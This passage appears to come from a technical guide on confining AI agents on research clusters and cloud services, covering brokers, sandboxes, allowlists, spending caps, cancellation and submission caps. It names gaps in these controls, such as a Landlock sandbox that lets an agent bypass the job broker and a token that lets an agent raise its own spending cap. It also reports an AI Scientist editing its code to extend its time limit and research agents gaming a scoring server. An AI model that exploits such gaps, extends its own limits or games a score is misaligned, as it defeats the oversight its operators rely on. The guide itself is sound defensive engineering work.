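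Wisconsin's advice is less restrictive. CHTC lets agents edit scripts, write job files and troubleshoot, but wants scientific computation to go through HTCondor, the center's scheduler. This keeps much of the benefit of using an agent and moves heavy work to machines where a scheduler can limit it. CHTC also says users should review commands before an agent runs them, and should not let agents query the scheduler in tight loops or run unattended for long periods. Purdue University's computing center, RCAC, similarly requires agents' nontrivial computation to go through Slurm, with an explicit time limit in case the agent loses track of a job. FASRC, which runs the Harvard cluster, expects users to monitor their agents and may introduce automatic controls if agents become disruptive.

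The weakness of this approach is that it depends heavily on users' diligence. In one of Ross's examples, a user asks an agent to "run at scale" and the agent submits 10,000 separate jobs. Ross also worries that any safeguard can make people less careful, because they assume whatever the system allows is safe.

A separate account for the agent would enforce some limits automatically. *Admin Hardening Options*, a personal analysis without formal security review, describes giving a user called alice a second account, alice_ai, for the agent. The operating system then stops the agent from reading alice's keys and private files. In the example configuration, the agent's account can use up to 64 processor cores and 2 GPUs, run 10 jobs at a time and have 20 submitted at once. The agent told to run at scale would have to stop at 20 jobs until some finished. The cluster's records would also separate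 the agent's activity from alice's, so nobody would have to infer which activity was the agent's, as Zheng and colleagues did.

The main disadvantage is the work of setting up new accounts, groups and permissions on shared data. The agent also still executes commands directly rather than through a mediator. Its credentials are weaker, but it can damage anything that alice_ai has permission to change.

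*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific workflows that makes the opposite choice. The platform runs every agent under its user's own identity, so the agent has no privilege that the user lacks, and the scheduler attributes each job to the person responsible. By default, submitting a workflow requires the user's confirmation, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Accountability is a good argument against one agent account for a whole lab, where it might be impossible to tell whose agent had done what, but a weaker argument against alice_ai, whose owner is obvious.

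### Where the check sits

What a check can catch depends on where it runs. According to USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, the University of Southern California puts one in the agent's own software. A small program reads each command before the agent runs it, then allows it, blocks it or asks the user. On the login nodes, it blocks `mpirun`, which starts large parallel computations. It asks the user before any `sbatch` command. It can also block a destructive command aimed at another group's folder, even if the file permissions would allow it.

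This kind of check covers only what the agent declares. If the agent proposes running `python script.py` on a login node, the check prompts the user for confirmation. Once the user agrees, the script can delete files or contact a server without making another tool call that the check could inspect. USC CARC acknowledges that users can also install their own copy of an agent, and that a hard boundary requires network and credential controls.

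Metere's gate narrows the gap by reading the scripts that a command refers to and refusing any launch it can't fully parse. In a test with sixteen agents, it refused all 24 launches prompted by planted instructions and allowed all 108 legitimate ones. The gate covers only launches made through the agent's command tool, so any other route to the scheduler needs its own controls.

OpenAgentFlow covers more kinds of action. It converts clicks, API calls and tool calls into a common format and checks each one before it takes effect. Because it keeps a history of the session, it can catch harmful combinations of ordinary steps, such as when one agent reads payroll data, another includes it in a budget report, and a third sends the report to a customer. On 1,220 cases from a public benchmark, the system classified 97.6% of actions correctly and interfered with 2% of the safe ones.

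Chen and colleagues' guarantee covers only actions that pass through the software they have connected to the checker; other actions go unchecked. The history has the same limit, since the system can trace payroll data only if it recorded the data's arrival, and it may fail to recognize a disguised version.

A check at the machine's boundary also covers scripts, because every program on the machine has to act through the same channels. The operating system carries out every deletion, whether it comes from a tool call or from inside `clean.py`, so the operator can have the operating system refuse access to certain files. A program also needs the network to reach a server and a credential to submit a job, so the operator can send all network traffic through a filter and keep the only credential in the broker.

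However, the boundary must have no gaps. The sandbox in *Admin Hardening Options* normally hides the service that Slurm uses to authenticate users, so the agent can submit jobs only through a broker outside the sandbox. But the sandbox can run on any of three technologies, and one of them, Landlock, can't block connections to that service. An agent in the Landlock version can bypass the broker and submit any job, even though the broker and its rules are the same. NERSC, a US supercomputing center, warns that the boundary is also weaker than it appears if an agent's tools start programs that don't inherit the sandbox's rules.

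Boundary checks also have less information than checks on tool calls about what an action means. A network filter may detect that a script is sending two megabytes to an approved mail server, but not that the attachment contains salaries. It makes sense to use both, with boundary checks for confinement and checks on tool calls to help with authorization.

### What a queue costs

The most obvious drawback of queued execution is the wait. Almost a third of the agents' jobs at Harvard finished within a minute, and a ten-minute wait for one of those would be at least ten times as long as the job itself. Long waits also encourage agents and users to bypass the queue. Zheng and colleagues found that agents used the cluster's test machines disproportionately, perhaps because jobs start faster there. Giving short jobs priority would help, but an agent could exploit this by splitting a long job into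 many short ones and saving its progress between them.

A broker with access to several clusters can recover some of the lost time. Xie and colleagues tested their broker with 83 jobs on four supercomputers. When every job went to the same site, the median delay relative to the fastest placement they observed was 42 seconds. With the broker, it was 4 seconds.

Maintaining the rules takes staff time, because someone has to update them as machines, software and projects change, and test them before they affect real work. USC CARC's staff ran hundreds of artificial tool calls through their check, then more than sixty realistic scenarios on the cluster. They also ask users to report anything that blocks legitimate work. In Chen and colleagues' 300-case test, OpenAgentFlow wrongly blocked 10 of 128 acceptable actions. At that rate, a group whose agents submitted 500 legitimate jobs would have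 to sort out about 39 false refusals. The test included deliberately confusing cases, so ordinary use would probably produce fewer.

The broker is also a single point of failure. If it crashes, no agent can start a job, although jobs that Slurm has already started can continue. An attacker who takes control of it gets credentials that direct execution would have spread across many accounts. Metere criticizes existing launch gates for trusting the machine they run on, since whoever controls that machine can remove the gate.

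Metere's alternative spreads the decision across several coordinating machines, each with its signing key in a separate hardware device. A supervisor accompanies every process of a job and pauses it if its permission lapses. The design added about three seconds to a job's start, and in twelve staged attacks the system stopped the affected processes instead of letting them run unsupervised. Metere works for Enclawed, the company that develops the system, so independent tests would be valuable. The design can also reduce availability, because all supervised jobs stop if fewer than two coordinators are running.

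A small lab may reasonably decide that this is too complex. It could run one broker with narrow, short-lived credentials and accept that new jobs have to wait when the broker is down. But it shouldn't let agents fall back on their users' accounts, because then anyone who could crash the broker could restore direct execution.

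## Allowlists for jobs, commands and network addresses

A broker needs rules for deciding most requests without a person, because agents make too many for people to read. The usual starting point is an allowlist, a list of what the agent may do. The broker refuses everything else.

The alternative is a blocklist, which permits everything except what is on it. If a request takes a form that nobody expected, a broker with an allowlist refuses it, which at worst delays some legitimate work, but a broker with a blocklist lets it through. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent, gives the example of a rule that blocks commands beginning with `git push` but doesn't match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing.

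### How a check works

The broker has to normalize the request, which means rewriting it in a standard form, before comparing it with any rule. Suppose an agent wants its output to go to `runs/agent-7/../../shared/models`. The path begins with the agent's own folder, but each `..` means "go up one level," so it leads to `shared/models`.

The broker then looks for a rule that matches the request's operation (such as starting a job), its arguments (such as the number of GPUs) and its target (such as an output folder or a web address). If no rule permits the request, the broker refuses it.

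When several rules match and disagree, Claude Code applies deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, and the first match decides. A narrow allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a broad deny rule. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reaches the same result by applying the strictest matching rule, according to OpenAI's *Rules*.

Claude Code and Codex both apply allow rules narrowly when a request is hard to normalize. In Claude Code, an allow rule covers a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) only if both the link and its target match, while a deny rule applies if either one matches. Codex splits a chain of simple commands and checks each one, but it treats a script with features such as variables or wildcards as a single command. A rule that allows `git add` therefore doesn't cover such a script, even if the script contains `git add`.

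The policy below is an invented example for the fine-tuning agent described earlier. *ASCEND* (Liu, Herath and Petersen, 2026) describes a system for running agents' jobs on university clusters and proposes a similar format for jobs.

```
jobs:
  finetune:
    code:     an exact version from lab/train
    data:     reviews-v3 or reviews-v4
    gpus:     1 to 8
    hours:    1 to 12
    output:   runs/agent-7/
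    hold if:  gpus x hours is over 50
commands:
  allow:      git status
  allow:      pytest tests/
network:
  allow:      downloads from pypi.org
  hold:       any other host
everything else: refuse
```

Suppose the agent asks to run `finetune` on `reviews-v3` with 4 GPUs for 6 hours, using an exact code version and writing to `runs/agent-7/reviews`. Every value is in range, the output stays in the agent's folder, and 4 × 6 = 24 GPU-hours is below the 50 GPU-hour threshold, so the job joins the queue. If the agent asked for 8 GPUs for 10 hours instead, each value would still be in range, but the job would go to a person because it totals 80 GPU-hours.

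Next, the agent submits `timeout 60 pytest tests/ && python clean.py`. The broker removes `timeout 60`, which only limits how long the tests can run, and splits the rest at `&&`, which joins two commands. The allowlist contains `pytest tests/` but not `python clean.py`, so the broker rejects the whole request.

Finally, the agent tries to download a file from `data.example.org`. The policy doesn't list that host, so the broker holds the connection until a person decides whether to allow it.

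### Job templates and action contracts

A named job template is the strictest kind of rule in this policy because it fixes everything except a few values. *LARA-HPC* (Dawson, Beal and colleagues, 2026) describes one for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. A researcher writes the batch script, which tells the scheduler what to run and with what resources. The script sets a two-hour limit and the software environment, but leaves blank the number of machines and two settings for parallel computing. The agent can fill in those values but can't change the rest of the script, and it has no shell or direct access to the scheduler.

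Each blank in the template needs a range as well as a type. If the template requires only that the number of machines be a whole number, the agent can still ask for 10,000.

Templates limit what an agent can investigate, because it can't use a method that nobody prepared. For example, a researcher calculating the energy needed to break a molecule into atoms may want to try different approximations for the electrons or a finer grid, and each variation needs another tool or parameter. Dawson and colleagues found this too restrictive, so in their full system a model writes new code. The code then goes through several checks for programming and scientific mistakes. In one of them, a dry run, the simulation program examines its input without doing the full calculation. The checks aren't meant to find harmful side effects, so the code still needs a container that limits what it can reach.

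Xie and colleagues leave more choices open. Their agent uses a small set of operations, such as `submit_task`, `move_data` and `cancel`, and describes each job by the minimum and maximum resources it could use. An AI assistant can draft the description and attach its reasons and a confidence level, but neither exempts the request from the system's fixed rules.

A typed action contract applies the same approach to actions in general. In *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, Sohail and Haider (2026) describe contracts for an application that manages a company's clients. The contract for creating a client includes:

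- a schema, which lists the fields and their types
- a permission test, which checks whether the current user may create clients
- a validation function, which applies the same rules as the application's ordinary forms
- an execution function, which calls the application's existing service for creating clients.

The system shows the model only the actions its user may perform, and tests permission again just before execution. If the test for an action crashes while the system is compiling the list, it leaves the action out. GitHub similarly uses a list of the writes an agent may request.

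Sohail and Haider ran 25 tasks, most of them designed to provoke errors, once with all the checks on and once with permission filtering, validation and confirmation off. With the checks on, the system completed 23 tasks and made no unsafe changes. With those three off, it completed 17 and changed the wrong record twice.

The checks helped the agent finish tasks partly because their error messages were more useful. When a user asked for a new client called Acme, validation returned an error listing the missing fields, email and phone, and the agent asked the user for them. Without validation, the agent learned only that the request had failed, and it guessed values until the third attempt succeeded.

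An allowlist can't catch the wrong-record errors. In one task, a user asked to update John's phone number when there were three clients named John. The user had permission to make the change and the data was valid, so a rule about the action or its format would have allowed it. With the checks on, the system returned all three names and made no change until the user chose one. It did this in three of four ambiguous tasks.

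In this small study, Sohail and Haider ran each task once per condition, with one application and one older model, GPT-4o-mini. They turned off all three checks together, so the results don't show how much each one contributed.

Liu and colleagues tested a validator for job requests more aggressively. They gave it 30 prohibited requests, some of which hid the violation in an environment variable or behind six megabytes of padding. The validator rejected 29 and held the other, a request for 10 node-hours, because anything over 8 needed a person's approval. It also rejected 3 of 14 legitimate requests because its blocklist searches for prohibited text, which those requests contained only in notes about what not to do.

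The agent could also submit jobs without going through the validator. It had a shell in the researcher's account, and in all four of the paper's scientific case studies it submitted jobs with ordinary scheduler commands. The policy files belonged to the same account, so the agent could probably have edited them. A broker should keep its allowlist where the agent can't edit it.

### Command patterns

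A command pattern is looser than a template, because it usually fixes only the start of a command and lets the agent write the rest. In Claude Code, `git log *` permits any command that begins with `git log`, and `git *` permits every git command. The space before the asterisk matters, because `ls *` permits only `ls`, which lists files, but `ls*` also permits `lsof`, a different program.

Patterns for restricting a command's arguments are fragile. Anthropic's example is a rule meant to let `curl`, a download program, reach only GitHub. The rule fails to match if the agent puts an option before the address or writes `https` instead of `http`. Anthropic suggests blocking programs like `curl` and giving the agent a separate tool that checks the host name. To reduce mistakes in Codex rules, people can attach examples of commands that a rule should and shouldn't match, and Codex tests them when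 it loads the rule.

Interpreters such as Python are a more serious weakness because they run whatever code they receive. An agent that may run any command beginning with `python` can do almost anything its account permits, even if the policy blocks the usual commands for deleting files or opening network connections.

Other programs can have the same effect. Package managers can often run scripts stored in a project. Even `pytest tests/` in the example policy can let a coding agent run any code, because pytest executes the test files and the agent can usually edit them. The operator could make those files read-only, or accept the risk and rely on the container to limit the damage.

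Many people write very broad rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active command-line users had written a shell allow-rule as of June 2026. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules allowing an interpreter. If all three figures are shares of active users, almost everyone who had written a rule had one that permitted nearly anything. Anthropic adds that the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

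People probably use broad allowlist rules mainly for convenience. Agents write many short scripts, and a rule for one exact command doesn't cover the next. A single broad rule removes most of the approval prompts.

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user, ignores broad allow rules because they would let the commands that could do the most damage skip the classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists three types: blanket shell access, wildcard rules for interpreters, and package managers' commands for running scripts. Anthropic acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply. Auto mode doesn't edit the user's settings file, so the broad rules return when the user switches to another mode.

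Users can also switch off permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them off. Anthropic notes that in this mode deny rules still block commands but allow rules have no effect. This leaves only a blocklist, which has the weaknesses described above.

Command rules are more useful as an addition to a sandbox than as a substitute for one. In Codex, they determine which commands can run outside the sandbox. Codex may also suggest a new rule when it needs to run a command outside it. OpenAI tells users to review these suggestions carefully, which is sensible because the agent is proposing to extend its own permissions.

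### Network destinations

A network allowlist is even looser, because it restricts where programs can connect but not what they do on the machine. However, when it works at the machine's boundary, it also covers connections made by scripts.

NVIDIA's *Network Policies* describes the network rules for NemoClaw, software that runs agents in a sandbox. By default, the agent can reach only listed addresses. A rule can specify the host, port, request type and path, and which programs may connect. For example, when the agent's model runs on NVIDIA's own service, the rule allows listed programs to fetch the list of models and request a response from one, and nothing else. GitHub isn't on the default list, so an operator has to add it if the agent needs it.

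If the agent tries to reach an unlisted host, the sandbox blocks the connection, logs the attempt and shows it to the operator. According to NVIDIA's *Approve or Deny Agent Network Requests*, the operator sees the host, the port, the program that tried to connect and, when available, the type of request and the path. If the operator approves, the agent can keep connecting to the host until someone destroys the sandbox and creates a new one. The operator can also approve all waiting requests at once, which saves time but makes it easy to approve a host without looking at it.

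Waiting for an answer is more expensive in a queued job than in an interactive session. A 4-GPU job that sits idle for eight hours overnight wastes 32 GPU-hours, or about $112 at the price used earlier. It is better to list the necessary hosts in the job specification, so that the operator can decide whether to allow them before the job takes any GPUs.

Wildcards in domain rules also need care. In the rules for Claude Code's web-fetching tool, `*.example.com` covers every subdomain of example.com. The pattern `example.*` covers example.org but not example.evil.com. If it covered both, an attacker could register evil.com and create an address that the rule matches.

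An operator can also make the list so broad that it hardly restricts anything. NemoClaw has four preset levels. The default adds sources of software packages and models, and the next adds services such as email and messaging. The broadest lets every program connect to almost any address on the two standard web ports without anyone's approval. NVIDIA warns that an agent could then send files or credentials from the sandbox to any service it can reach, and says to use this level only for trusted personal work. Even with a short list, a permitted service can carry traffic it wasn't meant to carry.

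### Policies that depend on earlier actions

The rules so far apply to each request separately, so they can't block harmful combinations of requests like the one in the earlier payroll example. Similarly, a customer service agent may need both to read customer data and to send email, but an email it sends outside the company after reading the data may contain that data.

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, define such a rule, or policy, as a function π(A, P, s, Σ) that returns the probability that an agent's proposed action would violate the policy. A is the agent, P is the sequence of steps it has completed, s is the proposed action, and Σ is a record shared by all the organization's agents.

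The simplest allowlist uses only A and the type of action. It gives 0 if the action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't. Because it ignores P, it treats an email the same whether the agent sends it before or after reading customer data.

Kaptein and colleagues' policy against data leaks scores an agent's attempt to send something outside according to what the agent has already read. Each data source has a sensitivity level, and the score is the highest level the agent has read during the task, divided by the maximum level. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 4, and customer data is at level 3. An external email scores 0 if the agent hasn't read anything sensitive, but the same email scores 0.75 after the agent reads customer data. The organization decides which scores should lead the system to hold or block an action.

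To do this, the system can store a few values for each task, such as the highest sensitivity level so far, the number of steps, and whether a person has given approval, and update them after each step. It doesn't need to reread the whole history for every request. People also have to label the data and keep the labels current, which may be more work than storing the values.

The highest level never falls during a task. Once the agent has read customer data, it may have to wait for approval of every external message, including harmless ones. A new task can start from zero, but only if it can't read files left by the old one.

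The stored record is harder to manage when several agents work together. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm that must keep information about pending deals away from its traders. An advisory agent reads deal data, then delegates a task to a trading agent. Neither agent breaks a rule on its own, so the system needs the shared record to detect the problem. If two agents act at almost the same time, one check may use the record before the other agent's update arrives. The system can prevent this by making each check wait for the latest version, but that slows the agents down. If the checking system fails, Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping all the agents wherever regulations require the checks.

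Large sets of policies can also interact in unexpected ways. Kaptein and colleagues combine the scores into the probability that an action violates at least one policy:

1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

A single policy with a score of 0.1 probably wouldn't stop an action, but ten such policies combine to a score of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, which might. Kaptein and colleagues therefore suggest running new policies in a trial mode, where the system records their scores without acting on them.

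The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. It describes a product from Kyvvu, a company Kaptein and Khan are affiliated with. The product's scores currently indicate the severity of a concern, not the probability of a violation. The arithmetic above would need probabilities, and estimating them would take many records of agents' actions that people had labeled as violations or not.

A policy based on earlier steps also depends on what the system counts as a step. If a script reads customer data and emails it within one job, a broker that checks only whole jobs has no sequence to examine. A queue runner could apply a simpler rule by giving each job access to customer data or to the network, but not both. It would also have to label the output of any job with access to customer data as customer data, so that a later job with network access couldn't read it.

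## Time limits, spending caps and cancellation

An allowlist controls which jobs an agent may run, but not how many. Under the example policy for the fine-tuning agent, any job of up to 50 GPU-hours joins the queue without a person approving it. An agent could submit ten jobs of 40 GPU-hours each and use $1,396 of compute, at $3.49 per GPU-hour, without breaking a rule. A broker therefore also needs limits on time, spending and the number of jobs.

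### What each limit bounds

| Limit | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time per job | How long one program runs, and so the cost of its hardware | The number of jobs |
| Total spending | The cost of all the agent's work together | How fast the money goes, and any harm that costs little |
| Jobs at once | The rate of spending, and how much of a cluster one agent can occupy | The total over weeks |
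| Submissions | How often the agent can use a service, such as a test server | The compute behind each submission |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, also rents out machines to run jobs. According to Hugging Face's *Pricing and Billing*, a job stops after 30 minutes unless the user sets a different timeout, and billing stops with it. Four A100 GPUs cost $10 an hour, so a job on them costs at most $5 with the default timeout and $60 with a six-hour one. These maximums don't include anything the program buys while it runs, such as calls to a paid model.

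A limit on simultaneous jobs gives people time to react. In RSI Arena, each agent had 1,000 GPU-hours and could hold 16 GPUs at once, so it would have needed at least 62.5 hours to use up its budget. An agent that could take all 64 GPUs might have used up the same budget overnight, in less than 16 hours.

Some agents have a limit on turns. The command-line version of ML Intern, Hugging Face's research agent, stops after 300 turns by default, and KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern* recommends a lower limit for experiments. A turn limit is a poor substitute for a budget, because an agent can launch an expensive job in a single turn.

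### Limits outside the agent's code

A time limit works only if the agent can't change it. In 2024, Sakana AI reported that its AI Scientist, a system for automated research, had hit the time limit on its experiments and tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent can do this without bad intentions if the limit is set in a script it has to get working, because raising the limit is one way to do that.

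A queue runner avoids the problem by keeping its own timer and killing the job's processes from outside the container. The script can still set a shorter limit for itself so that it saves its work before the runner stops it.

Spending limits also need to be distinguished from limits on side effects. Fastly's *Cap what your team spends on AI with AI Runtime Control* describes a gateway that passes a team's requests to AI models and tracks each engineer's spending through a virtual key. In its example, the gateway alerts administrators when a key has spent $300 in a month and blocks the key at $400. A limit of 500 requests per minute slows down any program stuck in a loop. These limits don't cover what an agent does on its own machine, so it could rewrite every file there without reaching any of them.

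A spending alert alone is weak protection against an agent that works overnight. The software developer Willison (2026), in *We’re going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything*, argues that paid services should cut customers off at their spending limit unless they opt out. The main objection is that a cap could take down a working business application, but Willison expects most businesses to prefer errors to a surprise bill of $10,000 or more. The objection is even weaker for an agent's experiments, because a business's customers rarely depend on them.

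Cloud providers have started to offer such limits, but the limits differ in what they stop. AWS blocks new resources about 7 days before a project would reach its monthly limit, but lets resources that are already running continue. Google's caps pause traffic to a service but leave its resources intact, according to Google Cloud. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that each cap covers one service in one project. An agent that uses three services therefore needs three caps, and some services aren't eligible for one.

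An agent can exceed its spending cap if the software checks usage only after each model call returns. GitHub's *Configure a session limit* describes a soft cap of this kind for Copilot agent sessions. With a cap of 30 credits, a session that has used 29 can still make a call that costs 5, and the software blocks the next call. An overshoot of one model call is usually tolerable, but a single training job can cost more than an agent's whole budget, so a runner has to estimate the cost before it starts the job.

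### A session budget in practice

ML Intern plans experiments, writes code, launches training jobs and publishes the resulting models. Hugging Face's *ML Intern API*, documented in June 2026, lets other programs assign tasks to this agent. Since nobody may be watching these tasks, most actions that would normally need a person's approval go ahead automatically while the session stays within its spending cap. The cap is $5 unless the caller chooses another figure, up to $500. It covers estimated spending on model calls, jobs and sandboxes for all the tasks in the session.

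The session pauses if the next action would probably cost more than the remaining budget, or if spending has already reached the cap. The caller then sees the proposed action and the state of the budget, and can either approve the action, usually with a higher cap, or refuse it and send the agent comments. If the caller approves without raising the cap enough, the session immediately pauses again.

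The main rule is:

pause if spent + estimate > cap

Suppose the cap is $200, the agent has spent $130, and it tries to run the 24 GPU-hour fine-tuning job, which costs up to $83.76. The total could reach $213.76, $13.76 over the cap, so the session pauses.

The caller could raise the cap to $214, or refuse and ask for a smaller job. The remaining $70 would pay for 4 GPUs for 5 hours, which would cost $69.80. But the agent expects the training to take a little under 6 hours, so a 5-hour limit would probably stop it shortly before the end. Unless the script had saved checkpoints, nearly all of the $69.80 would be wasted. Raising the cap is the better choice. The caller can see this only if the request includes the expected running time as well as the limit.

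A runner that allows several jobs at once also has to count the ones that haven't finished. Two $40 jobs would each fit into the remaining $70, but together they could bring the total to $210. If the runner checks the second job before the first has cost anything, it will approve both. To prevent this, it can reserve each job's full estimate at launch and release the unused part when the job ends. The rule then becomes:

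pause if spent + reserved + estimate > cap

By October 2026, ML Intern was also available in HuggingChat, Hugging Face's chat service. There it asks for a budget before spending anything and runs a small test before the real job, according to *The model that didn't exist, so you made it yourself* (sharma and Abid, 2026). One of the projects described in the paper produced a small model that rewrites prompts for an image generator. The compute cost $16, including the use of a larger model to label 8,797 example requests. Under the API's default cap, a project that cost this much would have paused for approval at least once.

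KDnuggets explains that the command-line version instead asks before risky operations in interactive mode and approves everything automatically in headless mode, which is meant for unattended runs. A budget described for one version may not apply in another.

### What the budget misses

The amounts that count toward the cap are estimates, and the bill may differ. A job's timeout limits what its hardware can cost, but the cost of the agent's own model calls is harder to predict, because nobody knows in advance how many calls the agent will need to fix a bug.

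In the ML Intern API, one decision covers every pending action. If a $2 test and a $90 training run are pending together, the caller can't approve only the test. The best option is to refuse both and tell the agent to propose the test again by itself.

The cap applies to each session, and an account can have ten live sessions. At the default setting, ten sessions could spend $50 without anyone's approval, and at the maximum setting they could spend $5,000. An organization that wants to limit its total spending also needs a cap on the account.

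An agent that calls the API directly can also raise its own spending cap. The API accepts the same token for submitting tasks, raising the cap and approving paused actions, and the cap in the latest request replaces the previous one. To prevent an agent from raising its cap, a separate broker could hold the token, set the cap and pass on only the agent's task.

A spending cap, like a time limit, does little to prevent quick, cheap damage. ML Intern's token needs permission to write to its user's repositories, so the agent could overwrite a model there well within a $5 cap.

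### Stopping everything an agent has started

Cancelling ML Intern's current turn doesn't stop the jobs the agent has already launched. If a user cancels one hour into a six-hour job on four A100s, the job can continue for five hours and cost another $50. The agent may not stop immediately either. Hugging Face notes that a response can still be in progress when the API acknowledges the cancellation, so the agent might have time to launch another job.

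Jobs should be able to outlive the agent's session so that a crash doesn't destroy hours of training. ML Intern's jobs continue if its server restarts, and Athanor's continue if an agent's session ends. But the runner has to distinguish a crash, after which jobs should normally continue, from a person stopping the agent, which should also end its jobs unless the person chooses to keep them.

A complete stop requires a list of the agent's child jobs, credentials that someone can revoke, and a runner that can kill the jobs. It could work like this:

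1. The runner refuses all new requests from the agent, and the credential service revokes its credentials.
2. The runner ends the agent's session.
3. It removes the agent's waiting jobs from the queue, then tells its running jobs to stop.
4. After a short grace period for saving work, it kills any processes that remain and checks that they have ended.

The runner should block new submissions and clear the agent's queue before it kills running jobs. If the agent could still submit jobs, it might mistake the cancellations for a technical fault and launch replacements. If the queue still held the agent's waiting jobs, the freed GPUs could go to them.

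The list of jobs should come from the runner's records, because an agent that has crashed or lost track of its work can't provide a reliable one. ML Intern's API lists the jobs launched in each turn, with their IDs, and a user can cancel each job with a single command. But these records survive a server restart only if the operator has set up permanent storage for them.

A job, such as a training script, can also start other jobs if it has a token that allows this, and those child jobs may not appear in the agent's list. The runner can withhold such tokens from jobs, or it can require every new job to be submitted with a reference to its parent and use those references to cancel child jobs along with the parent.

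Cancelling a job requires both revoking its credentials and killing its processes. A program with a revoked token can keep using a GPU it already has. A program may also have copied its token to another machine before the runner killed it, and the token would still work there.

Revocation can also take time. ML Intern's API caches the result of a token check for five minutes, so it may still accept a token for a few minutes after someone revokes it. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about remembered decisions of this kind. An operator who needs to stop an agent faster should also block its account at the runner.

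### Retries and duplicate effects

When a request times out, the caller knows only that no answer arrived in time. The job may never have started, it may still be running, or it may have finished but the reply was lost. In the last two cases, sending the request again can duplicate the work.

This could easily happen with ML Intern. A program can wait for a task's result, but by default the API replies after at most 900 seconds. If the task isn't finished by then, it keeps running on the server. A program that treats this reply as a failure and resends the task starts a second session, which may launch a second training job. The total cost of the fine-tuning job could then rise from $83.76 to $167.52. It is safer to request an ID immediately, which the API also allows, and use it to check on the task before resending it.

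An idempotency key would let the server itself recognize the repeat, but the API's documented request fields don't include one. The key is a label that the caller attaches to a request and reuses whenever it sends the same request again. In a queue runner it could work as follows:

1. The agent submits the fine-tuning job with the key `reviews-017`.
2. The runner stores the key with a copy of the job specification, then starts job 5521.
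3. The reply gets lost, and the agent sends the same specification with the same key.
4. The runner finds the key, confirms that the specification is unchanged, and returns the status of job 5521 without starting anything.

If the specification has changed, the runner should reject the request, because the agent has probably reused an old key by mistake. An agent that deliberately repeats an experiment, for example to measure how much the results vary by chance, uses a new key.

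The runner must store the key before it starts the job, in a database that accepts each key only once. Otherwise two copies of a request that arrive together could both start jobs. If the runner crashes after storing the key but before recording the job's number, it should check the scheduler for a job with that key when it restarts, and start one only if none exists.

This prevents duplicate jobs, but a new job can still repeat what an earlier one did. For example, a job might add 10,000 records to a shared dataset, then time out while calculating statistics. If the agent submits a new job with a longer time limit, that job needs a new key because its specification is different, and it adds the same 10,000 records again.

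The write therefore needs its own key, such as `add-batch-12`, that stays the same in both jobs. The service that manages the dataset then skips the batch it has already added and lets the job continue to the statistics. Some actions don't need a key. For example, replacing a file with a fixed version twice has the same result as doing it once, unless someone has edited the file in between.

Many services, including ordinary mail servers, don't check such keys. A broker can send the message itself and record that it did. But if the broker crashes between these two steps, its records won't show whether the message went out, and a person may have to check before the broker tries again. The retry may also need a new approval if the original has expired.

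### Submission caps on a scoring server

Limits on submissions matter most when each submission gives the agent information. For example, a scoring server holds the answers to a test and returns a score for a model or a set of predictions. Over many attempts, an agent can use these scores to learn about the test and raise its score without finding a better method.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues ran nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. A score of 0 meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant matching a strong model trained on the correct answers. The agents reached 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best method that two of the researchers had tuned by hand.

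The researchers removed the answers from the agents' sandboxes and put the scoring on a remote server, but the agents still found ways to game the score, including some that used the server's ordinary interface. Unlimited submissions made the problem worse, but capping them helped only if the cap was extremely tight, at about 10 submissions across hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully and gamed the score in the same ways.

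Ten submissions in 200 hours is one every 20 hours, which would leave an honest agent with very little feedback. Wen and colleagues give the number as an example from their own tasks, so the threshold could be quite different elsewhere. But the result suggests that a moderate-sounding cap, such as 100 submissions, may not make the scores reliable.

Limits on time and money don't solve this problem, because attempts can be very cheap. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a project that gave agents up to 48 hours to find training methods that reduce faults such as deception in small models. Each method could use one H200 GPU for about 30 minutes. At Hugging Face's price of $5 an hour, each attempt would cost $2.50 and 150 would cost $375.

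The project restricted what agents could learn from each submission. Agents sent trained models to a separate evaluator and never saw the test examples, and their instructions didn't mention one of the tests. A monitoring model also had to approve the code for each method before training. Edited code needed a new approval, and the evaluator did not score methods without one.

Even when no agent cheats, repeated scoring makes the winner look better than it is. The best method in this project had the highest of about 150 noisy scores, and some of its lead was probably luck. The researchers therefore tested the selected methods again in simulated conversations that had not been used to choose them.

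## Holding side effects back until they are checked

Allowlists and budgets require someone to judge an action before it happens, which is often hard. An agent fixing a bug might edit twenty files, and a reviewer who saw only the third edit couldn't tell whether the finished change would be good. The alternative is to let the agent work freely but hold back its side effects until a reviewer has checked the complete result. If the reviewer rejects it, there is nothing to undo.

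A system can hold back an agent's side effects in several ways. Staging applies a change to a copy that the agent can see but nobody else uses. Buffering records a request, such as "open an issue with this title," for another program to carry out later. Deferral postpones the decision about an effect until there is more evidence of what the agent is doing.

GitHub buffers an agent's writes until the agent finishes. Kairos, a monitor for coding agents by Hempel and colleagues, decides on effects while the agent is still working and holds only those that its policy can't settle.

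### Buffered writes in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts jobs automatically in response to events in a code repository. A repository's owner describes a task, such as sorting new bug reports, in ordinary language, and a compiler turns the description into a standard workflow. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview in June. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, dates the full release to October 28.

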